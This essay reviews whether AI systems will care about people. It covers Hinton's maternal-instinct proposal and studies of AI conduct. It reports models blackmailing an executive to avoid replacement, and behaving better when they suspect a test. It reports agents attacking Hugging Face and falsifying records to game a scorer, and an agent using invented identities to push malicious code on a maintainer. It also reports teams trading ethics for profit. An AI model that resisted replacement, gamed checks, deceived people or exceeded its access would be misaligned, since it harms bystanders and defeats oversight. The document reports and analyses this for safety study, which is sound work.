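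Helplessness alone doesn't protect a baby. In *The Female Line*, from the California Academy of Sciences, the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy describes langur monkeys whose resident male let the young jump on him like a trampoline. When new males took over a troop, they stalked mothers and bit their infants in the skull. The infants were equally helpless in both cases. The usual explanation doesn't require the new male to hate the infant; a mother who loses her infant becomes fertile sooner, so he can father his own young.

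Natural selection also explains much of a mother's care. A mother passes on half her genes to each child, so selection favours helping one child when that child gains more than her other children, including future ones, lose. If her care raises a baby's chance of survival by 50 percentage points, genes for giving that care tend to spread if it means 0.3 fewer surviving children later, but not if it means 0.7 fewer. This fits Hrdy's view, reported in Discover's *Maternal Instincts*, that mothers have long decided whether and when to rear infants, because a child needs about 13 million calories to reach adulthood.

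Humans carry none of an AI's genes, so this history gives an AI no reason to care about them. Developers could try to imitate selection by keeping the systems that treat people well, but they can only select on the behaviour they see. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), Hinton himself warns of a "Volkswagen effect", in which an AI notices that someone is testing it and behaves better. The name refers to the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests.

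Harrison Dupré objects that "maternal instinct" is dubious science, since many mothers don't bond with their babies at once and learn to care for them over time. Hrdy likewise tells Genetic Literacy Project (2022) that care is "a process" and "not a switch", though hormones prime mothers for it. National Geographic (2018) reports that when she met her newborn grandchild, her level of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, rose by 63 per cent. Her husband's rose by 26 per cent at first and by 63 per cent after several days. This is an anecdote about two people, but it suggests that care can grow through contact in someone who has never given birth. The objection counts more against the word "instinct" than against the proposal. The harder problem for the proposal is that both grandparents had brains that evolved to respond to babies.

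Hinton also argues that an AI able to rewrite itself would choose to keep its care for people. He says a mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose her instincts, because she knows the baby would suffer. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maker would resist reprogramming, and an AI with a distorted concern for people would preserve it just as a caring AI would preserve its care.

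*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) quotes Hinton answering "Not really" when asked in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun. Balogh built a small simulated world in which a network can bring water to thirsty people or earn reward from its own task. A "mother" network corrects it at first and then leaves. Balogh proves that if a learner's objective and inputs contain nothing about what happens to others, changing which outcomes count as harmful doesn't change what it learns, so care has to come from outside the learner's own reward.

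Balogh's network doesn't weigh care against reward. Suppose water is worth 5 to a thirsty person and a machine gives that person's welfare a weight of 2. Bringing the water counts for 10, so the machine does it if its own task is worth 3, but not if the task later becomes worth 50. Even a machine that cares about people more than itself can sacrifice a small interest of theirs for a large one of its own. Balogh instead gives each action a score for how acceptable it is to the people affected and blocks those that score below a half, however rewarding they are. (If every action scores below a half, the network must take one of the best.)

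The protected networks did no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, but the world had only 27 kinds of situation, and Balogh defined in advance what counted as harm. Balogh didn't test a "child" more capable than its mother, and has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism. Hinton's argument depends on the child making that choice.

### What a comparison can prove

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* describes the form that arguments from analogy share. One thing has a certain feature, a second thing is similar to it in the relevant ways, so the second has the feature too. People who use such arguments disagree mostly about which similarities are relevant.

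Matthew Barnett complained in 2024 that people choose comparisons for the picture they evoke. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had repeated a comparison of building AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and still tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't picked a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee illustrates how a good upbringing *could* fail, but he didn't see it as a reason to think that AI *would* turn out that way.

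Retrievers and chimpanzees each resemble AI in some respects. Developers select AI for good behaviour, much as breeders spent generations selecting friendly retrievers, whereas nobody bred chimpanzees to live with people. But an adult chimpanzee can overpower its keeper, which a retriever rarely could, so anyone worried about a large gap in power will find the chimpanzee more relevant. Those who trust the selection will prefer the comparison with the retriever.

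Several people replied that Barnett was asking too much, because most readers need something concrete and nobody can yet study the advanced systems under discussion. One critic said that Barnett's own picture of AIs "born directly into our society" made them sound like children. Barnett answered that he had labelled it as a picture, not an argument. Another critic thought people should judge the point of a comparison rather than the things compared, since a physics textbook can liken electromagnetic fields to shaking strings without claiming they are alike in every way.

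Others thought familiar comparisons could be more dangerous than strange ones. If you expect future AI to resemble today's chatbots, you may be confident about details that turn out wrong, while a comparison with aliens at least reminds you how little you know. Barnett doubted this, because many people already associate the word "alien" with a film monster bent on extermination.

A single case can prove that something is possible. Cortés's conquest shows that a few hundred men can bring down an empire, and a baby's case shows that a weak creature can be safe with a strong one. Estimating how likely an outcome is also requires counting the cases that went the other way. Asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Counting those, Cortés and Pizarro make two successes out of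 8 to 14, or roughly 14 to 25 per cent. But Kokotajlo added that the Americas had no other major empires to conquer, so the rate is two out of two if we count only expeditions that reached a major empire. The right rate for an AI depends on whether its position is more like that of an expedition that found little or one that had already reached an empire, and the history of Mexico and Peru can't settle that.

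## What have AI systems done when goals conflicted?

Researchers can test part of the argument on language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, by giving a model a goal and having a person obstruct it. The best-known test is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published in 2025 with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They put each of 16 models in charge of an invented company's email. In the main scenario, the model was instructed to serve American interests, but the company's new direction conflicted with that goal. The model then read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair.

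Although nobody had told them to blackmail anyone, many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless he dropped the plan. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

### Blackmail with and without a conflict

Lynch's team varied the scene to find the cause. The model did not blackmail anyone when it faced neither a conflict with the company nor a threat of replacement. In a second scene, with a conflict but no threat, some models leaked confidential documents to another company. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) points out that models also used blackmail when their replacement had exactly the same goals, though most did so less often.

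The argument about instrumental goals doesn't easily explain this last result. Russell's coffee robot resists being switched off because nobody else will fetch the coffee. If an identical robot is waiting to fetch it instead, the first robot loses nothing by stopping. A model that blackmails anyway must have some other reason. It may not have believed the email about its successor, it may value survival for its own sake, or it may be writing the scene as a thriller. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* suggests another explanation, that models obey to manage a threat and try to take control when obedience stops working. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

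Critics called the scenario contrived, and Lynch's team conceded much of this. The affair and the replacement appeared close together in a handful of emails, the model had few other options, and nobody had reported a deployed system doing anything similar. A model that has read a lot of fiction might also take a secret affair as a hint to use it. The 96 per cent is therefore the rate at which a model takes a harmful option placed directly in front of it, and is little evidence of how often the same model would look for one.

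Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that the scenario was a test. This may mean that tests understate the danger, but the researchers didn't control which runs the model treated as real, and whatever led it to do so may also have made blackmail more likely.

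*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) comes closer to an answer by changing what the model reads. It used a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained to accept facts stated in its instructions. Telling the model that the scene was a real deployment made no clear difference to how often it blackmailed. However, this was a different model, and it may not have believed the statement.

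The same study also varied the model's goal. With no stated goal, the model blackmailed in 11 of 60 runs. A goal of keeping the firm's work for its clients uninterrupted did not raise the rate, but a goal that put results ahead of ethics raised it to 23 of 60. Both goals gave the model something to pursue, but only the second also called for giving little weight to anyone in the way. If the result holds for other models, an instruction that lowers a model's concern for others matters more than having a goal to protect.

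### Newer models, and training against the test

Results on newer models vary widely. *TrustMI* (2026) ran the test on six openly available models, giving each an explicit goal and a threat of replacement. Qwen 3.5 27B took the harmful action in 76 per cent of its runs, and the other five never did. Each model had only about 25 runs, so a model that never took the harmful action could still have a true rate as high as 13 per cent.

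The main purpose of *TrustMI* was to adjust a model's internal level of trust in its user. A strong adjustment in one direction cut Qwen's rate from 76 to 8 per cent, and a mild one in the other direction raised it to 92 per cent, though the goal and the threat stayed the same. Goal conflict may give a model an incentive, but how the model responds depends heavily on the rest of its character.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero in tests after training on invented scenes similar to them. However, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations very different from those scenes. Anthropic had as much success on its tests when it trained a model on examples of giving advice to a person with an ethical problem. This training took about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also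 did better on a broader assessment. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail anyone in these tests.

That is progress on a behaviour that was nearly universal in one scene a year earlier. But a developer that knows the test can train for it, and other failures remain. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more in leading models: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers. Coaching a whistleblower looks more like concern for somebody than indifference, though the developers didn't want the models to act on it that way.

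### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data for others. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an AI can attack software. Each task requires the agent to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting one particular weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

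Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of them, about 22 per cent, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from two AI safety organisations, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and looked for a general way to get a passing result on tasks they couldn't do. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

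The agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task, but they expected the automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for getting the data the wrong way. According to METR, they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's report describes the aim more simply as finding the solutions. METR's account fits the evidence better, since many of the agents were confident that no legitimate solution existed. On either account, they wanted a passing score and were interested in Hugging Face only for what it might contain.

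The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up the check they feared, so they could have passed by handing in the data they already had. Their goal of passing therefore did not conflict with Hugging Face's wish to keep its systems private, but their mistaken belief that it did was enough to cause the attack. Arguments about what an ideally rational agent would do leave out this kind of harm, because such an agent would not attack a bystander over a rule that nobody was enforcing.

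The agents ran their own code on 41 parts of the system that serves Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI calls their actions "a byproduct" of trying to solve the evaluation. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

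The agents' later behavior also suggests indifference more than hostility. Their activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after they failed to find anything useful about the scorer. Agents that valued the damage would have had no reason to scale back. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, including those of all the main coordinators that METR identified.

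METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that the agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. A month earlier, Fortune had suggested that the models may not have thought of what they were doing as cheating. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. At least one refused, calling the activity malicious.

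So the agents could tell right from wrong in this case, as GPT-4o could when Thorstad asked it about curing cancer, but nearly all of them went ahead. We can't infer the size of λ in the formula from whether an agent knows what would harm somebody.

The agents did seem to care about one another. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn about the scorer. Recruiters pressed agents near the end of their runs to volunteer, and one agent called its own contribution altruistic. Not all were so generous. One dropped a plan to tamper with the scoring after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and carried perhaps a 20 per cent risk of failing its own task. Agents can care about other members of their group while giving no weight to anyone outside it, which is discouraging for people who hope that several AIs would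 keep one another in check.

### How far to trust the agents' reasoning

Most of what anyone knows about the agents' motives comes from their chains of thought, the text a model writes to itself before it acts. METR's team had about 1,300 of them. They are more believable than usual because the agents showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, although at least a fifth showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions and about 7 per cent did so in small tests. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning. In the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the scorer, not human readers.

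A sincere chain of thought can still be a poor guide to why a model acts. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent took over parts of the computer it wasn't meant to use, changed the time, and got its reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common over one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. By July, the agents may have been acting partly from habit, and their reasoning about scores may have explained only part of what they did.

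The records were also too long for people to read, so METR's team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although about 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The team found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and warned that its summaries may be too charitable. OpenAI set the dates in scope, agreed the questions with METR, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report leaves out nothing important to its conclusions as a result, except where noted.

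OpenAI's own model did most of the damage. OpenAI describes it as an internal-only research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later tested how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software ordinary ChatGPT users get could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. That result matters for estimating the risk from everyday use, though it's OpenAI's own figure and nobody outside the company has checked it.

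### Fake identities and a suspicious maintainer

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found agents in one of its tests targeting real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test, in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network over a total of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test.

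Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The behaviour was less varied than the Mythos 5 figures suggest, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into publicly used software. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited what it had written earlier to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

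AISI concluded that the agent was trying to finish its task and that the deception was a by-product. The maintainer was an obstacle, like the householder's termites, but the agent needed the maintainer's cooperation and so tried trickery. Like OpenAI, AISI had made some tasks harder than it intended. Errors in the instructions led agents in a number of runs to think the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules. But in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to succeed within them.

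Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI writes that this instruction had not seemed clearly necessary for models with safety training. Its evidence so far is mixed, and it can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, it showed poor judgement, but not necessarily a lack of concern for people.

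People could still stop the systems in both incidents. A suspicious maintainer rejected the code, and AISI shut down its runs within an hour of the alarm. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July, but it then shut the model down and blocked access to it. None of these agents had anything like the power over humans that the ant comparison assumes, so the incidents can't show how an agent with that much power would treat people.

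The behavior of the agents at OpenAI also fits badly with the picture of an AI that patiently seeks power. In Saklakov's model, a system with a lot of future reward to lose should be careful about provoking the people who can switch it off. The OpenAI agents risked provoking those people to pass a test. They behaved like agents with a narrow task and a short future. Such an agent is easier to catch than a patient one, but it is less deterred by the threat of shutdown.

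### Groups that earned more and cared less

Agents can also do harm when no single agent has decided to. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model in 12 scenarios where business success conflicted with ethical behavior. Ten scenarios were based on cases in which American regulators had punished a company, and the task was to advise a client. In the other two, the task was to write software.

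In one of the software tasks, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight units and sending one home costs one. If 25 patients in 100 have sepsis, treating only those 25 costs 275 units in total and treating nobody costs 100, so every missed case saves money. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 found most of the programs with the lowest costs, and those programs missed the most cases.

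Across the 12 scenarios, the teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. Shen and colleagues measured ethics mainly against Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused the work more often. When refusals were excluded, the single agents' lead on a seven-point ethics scale fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points. Human raters who read 74 of the proposals also preferred the single agents' proposals, rating them 0.72 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.38 for the teams' proposals.

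Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to how teams divide their work. A manager breaks the job into parts, and an agent asked only for a financial projection has no reason to consider who gets hurt. Agents tend to ignore anything the manager leaves out of the instructions, much as an optimiser ignores variables missing from its objective. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but the others ignored them and then stopped including them in the conversation.

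Teams of AI agents don't always behave less ethically than single agents. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores between the two shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the consulting tasks and almost vanished in the sepsis task. It didn't shrink at all in the other software task, which was to recommend news articles from a collection that included fake ones. OpenAI's GPT models showed no general gap, though for GPT-4.1 this was partly because teams and single agents both scored low. Agents that behave ethically alone may therefore still behave less ethically as a team, though better training of the individual agents sometimes helps.

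### When a strong bargainer meets a weak one

An agent can lose to a stronger one without any attack or deception. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The seller knew the wholesale price and the buyer had a budget, so when a deal was possible, the price could fall anywhere between the two. Within this bargaining range, any gain for one side was an equal loss for the other.

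Stronger models got better deals both as buyers and as sellers. Most models earned about 9.6 times as much in total as the weakest seller, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much. GPT-4o-mini made the largest profit per sale but lost so many sales that it earned less overall. Among six versions of Qwen2.5, the larger ones generally did better in both roles.

The seller's ability affected the discount more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points, or about $520 on a car with a list price of $20,000. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller moved the discount by up to 14.9 points, or nearly $3,000 on the same car.

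Some losses had little to do with the opponent. Buyers sometimes spent more than their budget or paid more than the retail price, and sellers sometimes accepted less than the product had cost them. Buyers with a large budget settled more readily, although their instructions were to get the lowest price they could. In these cases the models failed to pursue their own goals, and more capable models may do so less often. The models in this study were also at least a year old by late 2026, so the gap between today's strong and weak models may be much larger or smaller.

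Zhu and colleagues tested agents that had no human customers, so their results can't show whether the losing side would notice. It might not, because the buyer never learns the wholesale price, and a customer whose agent buys a car for 5 per cent below the list price sees a saving. To find out that a better agent would have got 10 per cent off, the customer would have to send one to bargain with the same seller.
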